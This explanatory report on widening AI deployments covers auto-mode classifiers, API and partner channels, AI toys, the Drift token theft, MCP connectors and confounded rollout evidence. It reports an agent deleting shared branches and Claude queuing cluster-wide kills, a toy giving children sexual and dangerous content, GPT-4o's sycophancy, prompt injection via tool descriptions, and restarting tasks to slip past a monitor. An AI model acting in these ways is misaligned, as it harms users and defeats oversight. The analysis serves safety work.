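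Anthropic designed these studies and graded the production sessions with the kind of technology it makes, and it benefits when customers let Claude do more. However, it brought in outsiders for attack tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed. In a separate outside test, no prompt injection attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Both sets of results are more independent than the rest of the evidence, but not fully independent, because Anthropic commissioned and published them.

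### The default spreads by plan and channel

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. Users initially had to turn it on. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that the new default took effect on 14 August.

| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode is the default | Where users or administrators have to choose it |
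|---|---|---|
| From 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Enterprise, the Claude API and cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Announced 22 October for the following week | New sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Enterprise, whose administrators will get an email before their default changes |

People who had chosen their own setting kept it. In August, Anthropic planned to extend the auto mode default in Claude Code to Enterprise, API and cloud customers within about a month, and said the delay would give administrators time to review the change. Some customers switched sooner, including Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

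The October step is harder to justify from the published evidence than the August one, because the August data are about Claude Code. Programmers can test code before it goes live and can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic warned in its February study that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that checking an agent's work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it. Someone using a Claude app to answer email or update a customer's account has fewer ways to undo a mistake. Anthropic says it tested auto mode internally and with outside attackers before making it the default in Claude Code, and used the findings to strengthen it across its products. But a miss rate measured on coding commands can't be applied to emails.

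### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes a case in which an agent destroyed shared data. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, stored on a programmer's computer, a shared server or both. The agent deleted all the branches on the server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

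In its brief account, Anthropic doesn't say how much work was lost or whether anyone recovered it. Deleted branches are often recoverable for a while, and colleagues may have had copies. The failure is still instructive because it happened when the agent had a vague instruction, permission to delete things on a shared server, and no reason to stop and ask. No one was attacking the agent, and it wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

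Asking the user for approval is only one way to prevent this. Letting the agent delete only branches on the user's computer or ones it had created (fencing) would also have worked, as would hiding the branches for 30 days before deleting them (staging). Both methods narrow what the agent can reach without changing its autonomy, and neither depends on the user reading a prompt.

In another incident, during a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

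### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. As Safin and Balta summarize their argument, risks to people rise as autonomy increases, and a semi-autonomous agent under meaningful human oversight offers a better balance of risk and benefit.

Small errors accumulate when nobody corrects them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 61% of the time. A person is also a different kind of check from another AI model. Auto mode's first classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it could share blind spots with the agent it was supposed to stop. It is also harder to hold anyone responsible when an agent acts alone, which matters a great deal for a benefits decision or a medical record.

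The usual reply is that the human oversight being defended often doesn't exist. If people approve six in seven dangerous commands, moving them from approver to observer gives up very little protection. Requiring approval may even make responsibility less clear, because the person who clicked "approve" appears to have made a decision she never really considered. Anthropic's February study argues against mandatory approval for a different reason. Experienced users tend to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in, so Anthropic expects rules that require approval of every action to create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits."

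Both arguments count against mandatory approval of every action, but neither shows that full autonomy is safe. Mitchell and colleagues' claim is about *meaningful* oversight, which a person clicking through dozens of requests a day isn't providing. Auto mode has a classifier check actions and returns control to the user when the classifier keeps blocking them, so it isn't full autonomy either. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports replacing a weak human check with a stronger automatic one, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

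Asking people about far fewer actions would make better use of their attention. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 0.8% are irreversible, a person who reviews only those would have eight to check. Judging by the fresh testers' 17%, eight prompts of the usual kind would still be a poor safeguard, so each would need to describe the consequence in plain language, such as "this deletes 40 branches that other people use". People may also be better at reviewing plans than individual actions, since they know what they want and already make most of the planning decisions.

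Limits on permissions don't depend on human attention. A payment tool that rejects refunds above €50 applies that limit to the thousandth request just as it did to the first. It would make sense for the energy supplier to let the assistant pay small refunds by itself after a two-day hold, and to leave the few large ones to the clerk, who would then have time to read each customer's file.

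## Reaching users through APIs, partners and integrations

Once the energy supplier lets a price-comparison site call its assistant over an API, the site can widen the user population, geography, features and autonomy without telling the supplier. The site writes the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, chooses who can use the assistant and in which countries, and can connect extra tools. It may also drop a safeguard, such as a screen in the supplier's app that asks customers to check a refund before accepting it. The model stays the same, and so does the €50 refund limit, because the supplier's own payment tool enforces it.

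The supplier also sees less of what goes wrong. Suppose expected harm in its own app is still 5 cents per conversation after staff prevent three quarters of the loss. On the comparison site, errors are twice as common because the site's instructions describe the tariffs badly. Customers complain to the site rather than the supplier, so staff prevent only a quarter of the loss. Expected harm there is 30 cents per conversation, six times as high. If half of all conversations come through the site, the true average is 17.5 cents, but a supplier that counts only the errors in its own app will record 5 cents.

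### Four channels compared

A developer can sell the same model through several channels. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT, through its own API, and through Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock, two cloud services that resell access to their customers. People can also use the model inside a partner's product, such as a toy or a programming tool. The partner usually gets the model through an API or a reseller, so there may be two companies between the developer and the user.

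Contracts differ, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Channel | What the developer can observe | What it can limit | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own app | Conversations, account history and complaints | Users, countries, features, permissions and volume | One user, one feature or the whole service |
| API | Requests, replies and the paying customer, but often not the person typing | The model's refusals, filters and each customer's volume | One customer, along with all of that customer's users |
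| Cloud reseller | Often only what the reseller passes on | Whatever is built into the model or agreed with the reseller | The reseller's right to offer the model, or one customer with the reseller's help |
| Partner's product | At most what the API or reseller shows | API limits and the terms of the contract | The partner's access, sometimes only after a notice period |

Some safeguards work only in the developer's own app. OpenAI's age prediction, for example, depends on the history of each user's ChatGPT account. Requests from a toy maker's server arrive under the toy maker's account, so OpenAI has no child's account to examine.

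A reseller may be just as safe as the developer. A large cloud company may know its business customers better than the developer does and have its own staff looking for abuse. A hospital may also have good reasons to keep patients' data away from the developer. But if the developer never sees those uses, its estimate of the failure rate, p, leaves them out.

### When the monitor stops a task

OpenAI runs the same kind of safeguard differently in different channels. Classifiers check the reasoning and actions of its Astra model and can stop what looks like unauthorized activity. OpenAI said in September 2026 that if the classifiers pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its programming tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In other channels, such as the API, the task stops.

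The company didn't explain the difference, but it designs the ChatGPT and Codex interfaces and can show users a question there. An API request may come from a person or from an unattended overnight job.

Stopping the task may be the stronger protection, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command when asked. But it also makes false alarms more disruptive. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Stopping can also leave a task half finished, for example if the energy supplier's assistant has cancelled a customer's old payment plan but not yet set up the new one.

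A partner that gets tired of interruptions could write software that restarts every stopped task. If the monitor catches a certain bad action 80% of the time and attempts are independent, the action has a 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. The developer therefore needs to count repeated stops for each customer as well as judge each action, and the partner needs to tell the developer what its software does after a stop.

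### A teddy bear running on GPT-4o

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it and other AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though the buyer could choose another model on a web page. It had no setting for the child's age.

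In short exchanges on mature topics, Kumma tended to give some information and then change the subject. Running on GPT-4o, it also told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and it explained step by step how to light a match when running on a Mistral model. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour on GPT-4o, it discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced new sexual subjects itself.

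The testers raised sexual topics first, sometimes persistently, and they accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. Their results show some of what the toy can do but don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary play. Still, a product for small children has to cope with an odd word picked up from an older sibling, and Kumma responded to such words by escalating.

Two other toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket with no connection to xAI's model of the same name, refused most of the dangerous questions and kept to its limits in longer conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, usually sent the child to a grown-up. Murray and colleagues found signs that at least three of the four toys they bought relied partly on OpenAI's technology. The exact models are unknown, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that what a toy maker builds around a model matters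 a great deal.

Some of the differences had little to do with filters. Miko 3 forgot almost everything between prompts, which made it a duller companion but also made its conversations less likely to drift. It sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game. No test of the language model would have found this failure, because the error was in the speech recognition.

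OpenAI had told Murray and colleagues that it monitors its services for violations and gives companies tools for detecting harmful content, but it was unclear whether toy makers had to use those tools. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after the test results came out. A spokesperson said FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

Monitoring might miss a case like this because an explicit conversation about sex may be acceptable in a product for adults but is a serious failure when the listener is five. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell these cases apart unless the toy maker's instructions mention children.

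### The bear comes back

FoloToy withdrew its toys, announced a safety audit of every product, and put them back on sale after what it called a full week of review. It is unclear which AI model its teddy bear, Kumma, then used. Landymore's Futurism article *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the choices on FoloToy's web page included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both could be true, since the bear lets its owner switch models. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI told Landymore whether OpenAI had restored access.

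Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that when PIRG asked again in 2026, OpenAI replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. FoloToy's claim may be false. The company may also have opened a new account under another name, gone through a reseller, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Closing an account ends a customer's access through only one channel, so the product may continue much as before unless the developer can recognize the customer elsewhere.

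PIRG also tested how easily a new developer can sign up. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes.

A sign-up form is only the first check, and the test doesn't show what the companies' monitoring would have caught once the toy was on sale. A dishonest toy maker could also lie on the form. But the question is easy to ask, and honest answers would give the developer a list of children's products to test and put under stricter filters.

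### How one chatbot exposed more than 700 organizations

A channel can also fail when nothing is wrong with the model's output. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pass likely customers to sales staff. To do this, it connects to their customer records, which many keep in Salesforce, a sales database. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service access another without a password.

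Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft, Drift's owner, kept its code. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and stole its customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected, including the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The researchers also found that the attackers had used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

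The harm came from the permissions granted with the integration. Nobody had to trick the chatbot, so no test of its answers would have revealed the danger. Each customer had taken the seemingly small step of connecting one chatbot to one database, but Drift's systems held credentials for hundreds of databases at once. In the expression for expected harm, a theft from the vendor makes s the sum of every customer's losses.

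Customers could still limit the damage. Okta, which sells login software, had no control over Drift's security, but it had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved network addresses, so the attackers' attempt to use its token failed. Cancelling the tokens did not fully fix the problem, because the stolen records contained other keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own in the copied data and had to replace them all.

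### Connectors that anyone can publish

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared format for connecting AI assistants to tools and data. It makes integrations much easier to build because each assistant and each tool needs only one connector. Ten assistants and 20 tools need 30 connectors with a shared format, but could need 200 without one, one for each pair. A program that offers a tool in this format is called a server, and anyone can publish one.

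A server receives whatever data the assistant sends it. It also supplies descriptions of its tools, which the model reads as text, so a malicious description can deliver a prompt injection before the assistant uses the tool.

The publisher can also change a server after people already trust it. In September 2025, security researchers found that an unofficial server for the email service Postmark had 15 harmless versions before its publisher added a line of code that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. A company that inspected an early version when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

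Servers from reputable companies have had problems too. In June 2025, Asana, which makes software for planning work, took its server offline after finding a bug that could show one customer's data to another. In January 2026, the security firm Cyata described three flaws in a server that Anthropic had published as an example for other developers. An attacker could exploit them through text that the assistant read. Combined with a second server that handled files, the flaws could let the attacker run programs on the user's machine. Testing either server alone would not have revealed this. Anthropic had fixed the flaws by the time Cyata described them.

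Security firms' scans in 2025 also found hundreds of servers that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in. These findings show that unsafe servers are common enough to plan for. They are much weaker evidence of how often people are harmed, because an exposed server may hold nothing of value and security firms look for failures. A company can reduce the risk with ordinary precautions such as approving each server by name, locking its version, and giving it a token that opens only the records it needs. Approving servers and locking their versions would have protected users of the early Postmark versions, as long as someone read the code before each update.

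A connector lets another firm change the energy supplier's deployment envelope. If the comparison site adds a server that reads customers' email, the supplier's assistant may gain access to private data and untrusted content at once, and the supplier may not know that the server exists.

### Who answers for what

The first set of rules is the developer's usage policy, a contract that every customer accepts. OpenAI's policy requires companies that build on its models to keep minors safe and not expose them to age-inappropriate content. In practice, this makes the toy maker responsible for children's safety even though, as OpenAI confirmed to Murray and colleagues, it doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use its models directly. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys advertised online as running on Gemini.

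RJ Cross, a PIRG researcher, objects that AI companies are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away." OpenAI disputes this, saying it runs classifiers to help protect minors and acts against developers who break its rules. In December 2025, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal questioned the toy makers instead. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys Exposing Children* (2025), from Blackburn's office, criticizes them for selling young children toys that rely on AI systems not meant for anyone under 13.

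Each company should answer for the part it controls. FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear and could have tested it for an hour before shipping it. OpenAI knew, or could have learned by asking, that its safeguards weaken in long conversations and that a customer was using the model in toys. Parents are in the weakest position because they often can't find out which model a toy uses, yet The National (2025) reports PIRG's view that they will have to be careful if companies and regulators don't act.

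Article 25 of the EU AI Act gives a legal answer for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes those used in hiring and in credit scoring. The Act places most duties on the "provider", normally the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Another firm becomes the provider if it does any of these things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may divide the duties differently.
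- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the comparison site put its own logo on the energy supplier's assistant, nothing would change under Article 25, because answering questions about bills isn't a high-risk use. If the site used the assistant to score visitors' creditworthiness, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier would no longer count as the provider of that version, but would have to give the site the information and technical access it needs to comply. The supplier could avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand, for example in its usage policy, that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. This would apply even if the statement didn't change what customers do.

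Article 25 might not have covered Kumma. Putting a chatbot in a toy doesn't automatically make the chatbot high-risk, because its status depends partly on whether toy-safety law requires an outside body to assess the product. The article also doesn't help a developer discover that a customer has changed a system's purpose.

### OpenAI's attempt to leave Cursor

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy, a small customer, within days. Leaving Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several companies, was much harder. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX, which by then included Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August.

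On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Cursor had the same users, features and models as before the sale. But a developer relies on its partner's promises about what it can't observe in the partner's product, and a new owner can change how reliable those promises are.

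The contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership, so if OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it could have lost the right to leave. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days. During that time Cursor would keep its existing models but get no new ones, including Astra, so the channel would stop widening immediately but stay open until the notice period ended.

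Customers cut off by a provider had little legal protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave. Cursor said it relied on OpenAI's models for only about 5% of its user traffic.

The cut-off would also have been incomplete. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that programmers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by entering their own API keys. They would then have been OpenAI's direct customers, but would still have reached the model through SpaceX's software. They would also have lacked the custom contract that OpenAI says it relies on to make large integrations safe. IDC also saw a competitive side to the decision, because OpenAI's Codex competes with Cursor.

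On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement. It keeps OpenAI's models in the product and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra, so it widens a channel that OpenAI had planned to close. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal has stronger protections for how the models and their outputs may be used, and that OpenAI also improved its own safeguards.

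Neither company has published enough detail to show how the protections work. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses about commercial motives, such as OpenAI's wish for more revenue before it goes public and SpaceX's hope of renting data centres to OpenAI. OpenAI's stated objection in August was to the owner, who has not changed. The new terms may give OpenAI better ways to detect and punish a breach, or it may have decided that the business was worth the risk. The cut-off never happened, so programmers who moved their work to another model because of the August notice did not need to.

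## Why widening several axes at once confounds the evidence

Suppose the energy supplier counts serious incidents, such as a refund sent to the wrong person. At first, only its own staff use the assistant, in one country, and a clerk approves every refund. The rate is 10 incidents per million sessions. Then, on the same day, the supplier opens the assistant to the public (A), lets it pay refunds without a clerk's approval (B) and launches it in a second country (C). The rate rises to 62 per million.

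The supplier now knows it has a problem, but not which change to reverse. The evidence is confounded because two or more possible causes changed together, so nobody can tell from the data which of them produced the result.

An invented example can come with the rate for every combination, which a real supplier wouldn't have:

| Users and approval | One country | Two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, with a clerk | 10 | 10 |
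| Public, with a clerk | 15 | 15 |
| Staff, no clerk | 12 | 12 |
| Public, no clerk | 62 | 62 |

Open access by itself adds 5 incidents per million sessions, because some members of the public are careless or dishonest. Removing the clerk by itself adds 2, since staff rarely request a refund that isn't due. The second country adds nothing. But opening access and removing the clerk together adds another 45 to those 7, because strangers can then get money out of the assistant without anyone checking. This 45 is an interaction, the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

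### One number, seven unknown effects

The supplier has seen only two of these rates, 10 and 62. Let a, b and c be what each change adds by itself, let ab, ac and bc be what each pair adds on top of that, and let abc be any extra that appears only with all three. The supplier knows that

a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc = 52

but one equation can't determine seven unknowns. Many sets of values add up to 52, and they call for different remedies:

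| Possible explanation | Rate after leaving the second country | Rate after bringing back the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The second country adds 52 | 10 | 62 |
| Open access adds 52 | 62 | 62 |
| Open access adds 20, unattended refunds 20 and the second country 12 | 50 | 42 |
| Open access adds 5, unattended refunds 2 and the two together another 45 | 62 | 15 |

The last row is correct, so a supplier that blamed the second country would withdraw from that country's market and still have 62 incidents per million sessions.

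More data of the same kind wouldn't help. After a billion sessions, the supplier would know the total of 52 precisely, but still wouldn't know how much each change contributed to it. The total also includes the effects of anything else that happened between the two periods, such as a fraud gang discovering the service.

Splitting the figures by user and country helps more. If the rate is 62 in both countries, the second country probably isn't the cause. If staff still use the assistant and their rate is 12, nearly all the trouble involves the public. But no refunds go through a clerk any more, so the supplier can't see that public use would be fairly safe with one. It might close the service to the public when it only needed to bring back the clerk.

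### The change that comes second gets the blame

Now suppose the supplier makes the changes one at a time. If it opens the service to the public first, the rate goes from 10 to 15, then jumps to 62 when the clerk leaves, so unattended refunds appear to add 47. If the clerk leaves first, the rate goes from 10 to 12, then jumps to 62 when the service opens to the public, so open access appears to add 50. The final service is the same either way, but the order of the changes will probably affect which team the supplier's managers blame.

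The same thing happens in reverse. From a rate of 62 incidents per million sessions, bringing back the clerk alone prevents 47, and closing public access alone prevents 50. Two teams that each took credit for one of these fixes would together claim 97 prevented incidents per million sessions, although the launch added only 52.

One way to settle the argument is to calculate each factor's main effect, which is the change it causes, averaged over the settings of the other factors. For open access this is (5 + 50)/2 = 27.5, and for unattended refunds it is (2 + 47)/2 = 24.5. These add up to 52, but no single step in the example changes the rate by 27.5 or 24.5. The supplier has to know who will be using the assistant to decide whether to remove the clerk, because the effect of removing the clerk depends on who the users are, and the average hides this dependence.

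Widening one axis at a time is still much better than widening three at once, because the supplier knows which step to reverse when the rate jumps. But it learns less than it might think. A supplier that removed the clerk as its second step has learned that unattended refunds are dangerous in a public service, but it may also withdraw them from its staff, for whom they raise the rate by only 2.

### Each change can pass its own test

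Suppose the supplier won't accept more than 20 incidents per million sessions, and tests each change separately before launch. It measures 15 for open access, 12 for unattended refunds and 10 for the second country, so all three pass. Adding the increases to the baseline of 10 gives a predicted rate of 10 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 17 for the full launch, which would also pass, but the actual rate is more than three times the limit.

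Multiplying the increases is hardly better than adding them, even though the terms in the expression for expected harm multiply. Open access raises the rate by a factor of 1.5 and unattended refunds raise it by a factor of 1.2, so multiplying gives 10 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 18. Neither calculation accounts for fraud that works only when the public has access and the clerk is gone. The same problem arises with an assistant that leaks private data in only one of eight feature combinations.

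To find the interaction, the supplier has to test public use without a clerk. A factorial design is a systematic way to choose such combinations. Testing the complete launch on a small scale would also reveal the high rate, which is an advantage over testing each change separately, but it wouldn't reveal the cause.

### How a bad change stays hidden

When several axes move together, a harmful change may not raise the overall incident rate. For example, a safer population can offset a riskier feature. Suppose existing users have 10 incidents in one million sessions. The supplier opens the assistant to property managers, who deal with bills for a living and would have only 4 incidents per million sessions. On the same day, the supplier also lets the assistant read photographs of meters, which doubles the rate for everyone.

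The existing users now have 20 incidents in their million sessions, and the property managers have 40 in five million, or 8 per million. The combined total is 60 incidents in six million sessions, which is still 10 per million. Without the photographs, the rate would have fallen to 5. A deployment manager who sees no change in the combined rate will probably conclude that the photographs are harmless and offer them to other customers.

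The overall rate can even fall while existing users become less safe:

| | Sessions | Incidents | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old group, before the launch | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Old group, after the launch | 1 million | 20 | 20 |
| New group, after the launch | 9 million | 45 | 5 |
| Everyone, after the launch | 10 million | 65 | 6.5 |

The old group's risk has doubled and total incidents have risen from 10 to 65, yet the supplier could truthfully announce that its incident rate has fallen by 35%.

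*Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021) describes a similar case in an ordinary software release at LinkedIn. A team tested a new way of bidding for advertising space. Campaigns reached more people and got more clicks overall, but those aimed at small audiences seemed to be spending less of their budgets. The team found this loss because it looked at those campaigns separately.

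A developer can do this only for groups it can identify. An energy supplier knows which customers joined after a launch, but the developer of a general assistant usually can't tell which users are adults in crisis.

### The model, the safeguards and the counting may change too

If, at launch, the supplier also changed the model, the safeguards and its incident detection, it would have changed six things, and a single comparison would combine 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible effects.

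The general release of Anthropic's browser extension in 2026 combined more users and fewer approvals with newer models and new safeguards. Anthropic's attack tests separate some of the effects of the models and safeguards, but they can't measure the combined effect of more users and fewer approvals.

Detection matters because the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of incidents detected. If the supplier's true rate stays at 20 while a new monitor raises that share from 50% to 90%, the recorded rate rises from 10 to 18 and a harmless launch looks harmful. If the true rate triples to 60 but the supplier now detects only one incident in six, because much of its traffic comes through a partner's site, the recorded rate stays at 10.

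OpenAI's counts of child exploitation reports have this difficulty. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI made 75,027 reports to the CyberTipline, which the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, or 69% more. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users over roughly the same period, and OpenAI may also have become better at finding this material. One user or one image can lead to several reports. The totals therefore can't show whether abuse became more common per user.

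Even when a rollout widens only one axis in stages, the product being tested can change between them. Mao and Bojinov point out that analysts treat a feature as the same throughout a phased release, although developers often modify it after the early stages. The LinkedIn team fixed the bidding problem, for example, so the next stage tested a different product.

Mao and Bojinov compare two versions of a feature by measuring each against users who still have the old product during the same stage. Suppose a new feature has 15 incidents per million sessions in the first stage, compared with 10 without it. The team modifies it, and in the second stage it has 15 again, but the rate without it has risen to 13. Relative to users without the feature, the first version added 5 incidents per million sessions and the second added 2, so the modification seems to have prevented 3. Comparing only the two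 rates of 15 would suggest that the modification achieved nothing.

This calculation assumes that each version would have had the same effect in either stage, which would be false if fraudsters discovered the service between the two stages. Still, banning all changes during a release would sacrifice improvements. Mao and Bojinov estimate that changing features between stages gave LinkedIn an additional 20% improvement in one of its main business measures. Their method allows small changes early, but then requires the final version to go through at least one stage with half the users.

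### GPT-4o: several improvements and one sycophantic model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of problems that followed several overlapping changes to a system. These accounts show how hard it can be to trace a fault to its cause. Because the changes didn't extend the system to new user groups or countries, they aren't evidence about how particular users or places affect risk.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model. This update included fresher data and changes to the use of feedback and memory. Each "had looked beneficial individually",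 but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The mechanism probably involves reward signals. In this part of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers by several measures, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score highly. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

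A made-up calculation shows how every separate test could miss this. Suppose the main signal needs at least half of the total weight to prevent flattery. It starts with 60%, and each of three changes removes 5 percentage points. Any one change leaves 55% and any two leave 50%, so tests of every change and every pair would pass. All three together leave 45%, and the model starts to flatter. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so the real mechanism may have been more complicated.

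OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong. Bundling the changes was therefore only part of the problem, since a good test for sycophancy might have stopped the launch even if nobody knew which change was responsible.

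By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so it made sense to roll back the whole update before finding the cause. But a full rollback also removes any good changes, and it can't show which change did the damage. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it still considered feedback a likely contributor, but also considered how the changes had combined. It said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

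OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. This was sensible, but it means a later rise in recorded sycophancy could come from better detection.

### Three faults that looked like one

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

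| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers were worse | Sonnet 4, at very different rates on different platforms |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and code contained obvious errors | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own API |
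| Compiler bug | Late August | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5 and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 on Anthropic's own API |

The complaints seemed to contradict each other because misrouting affected users unevenly. At the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but it never affected more than 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. A person's follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

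A fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads traffic across servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%. The change increased misrouting only because it interacted with the earlier fault. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with what seemed a standard change.

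An older workaround had also hidden the compiler bug. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip.) Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024 because its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025, its engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the deeper compiler bug began to affect users. A developer who removes an apparently redundant safeguard during a launch could make the same mistake.

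The delay had causes besides the overlapping faults. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, but its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there too as a precaution.

### Claude Code repeats the pattern

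Three more changes overlapped in the spring of 2026, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, which made Claude forgetful until a fix on 10 April.
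- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its answers short, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated experiments made the forgetfulness bug harder to reproduce. One, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were not using the same builds as the public.

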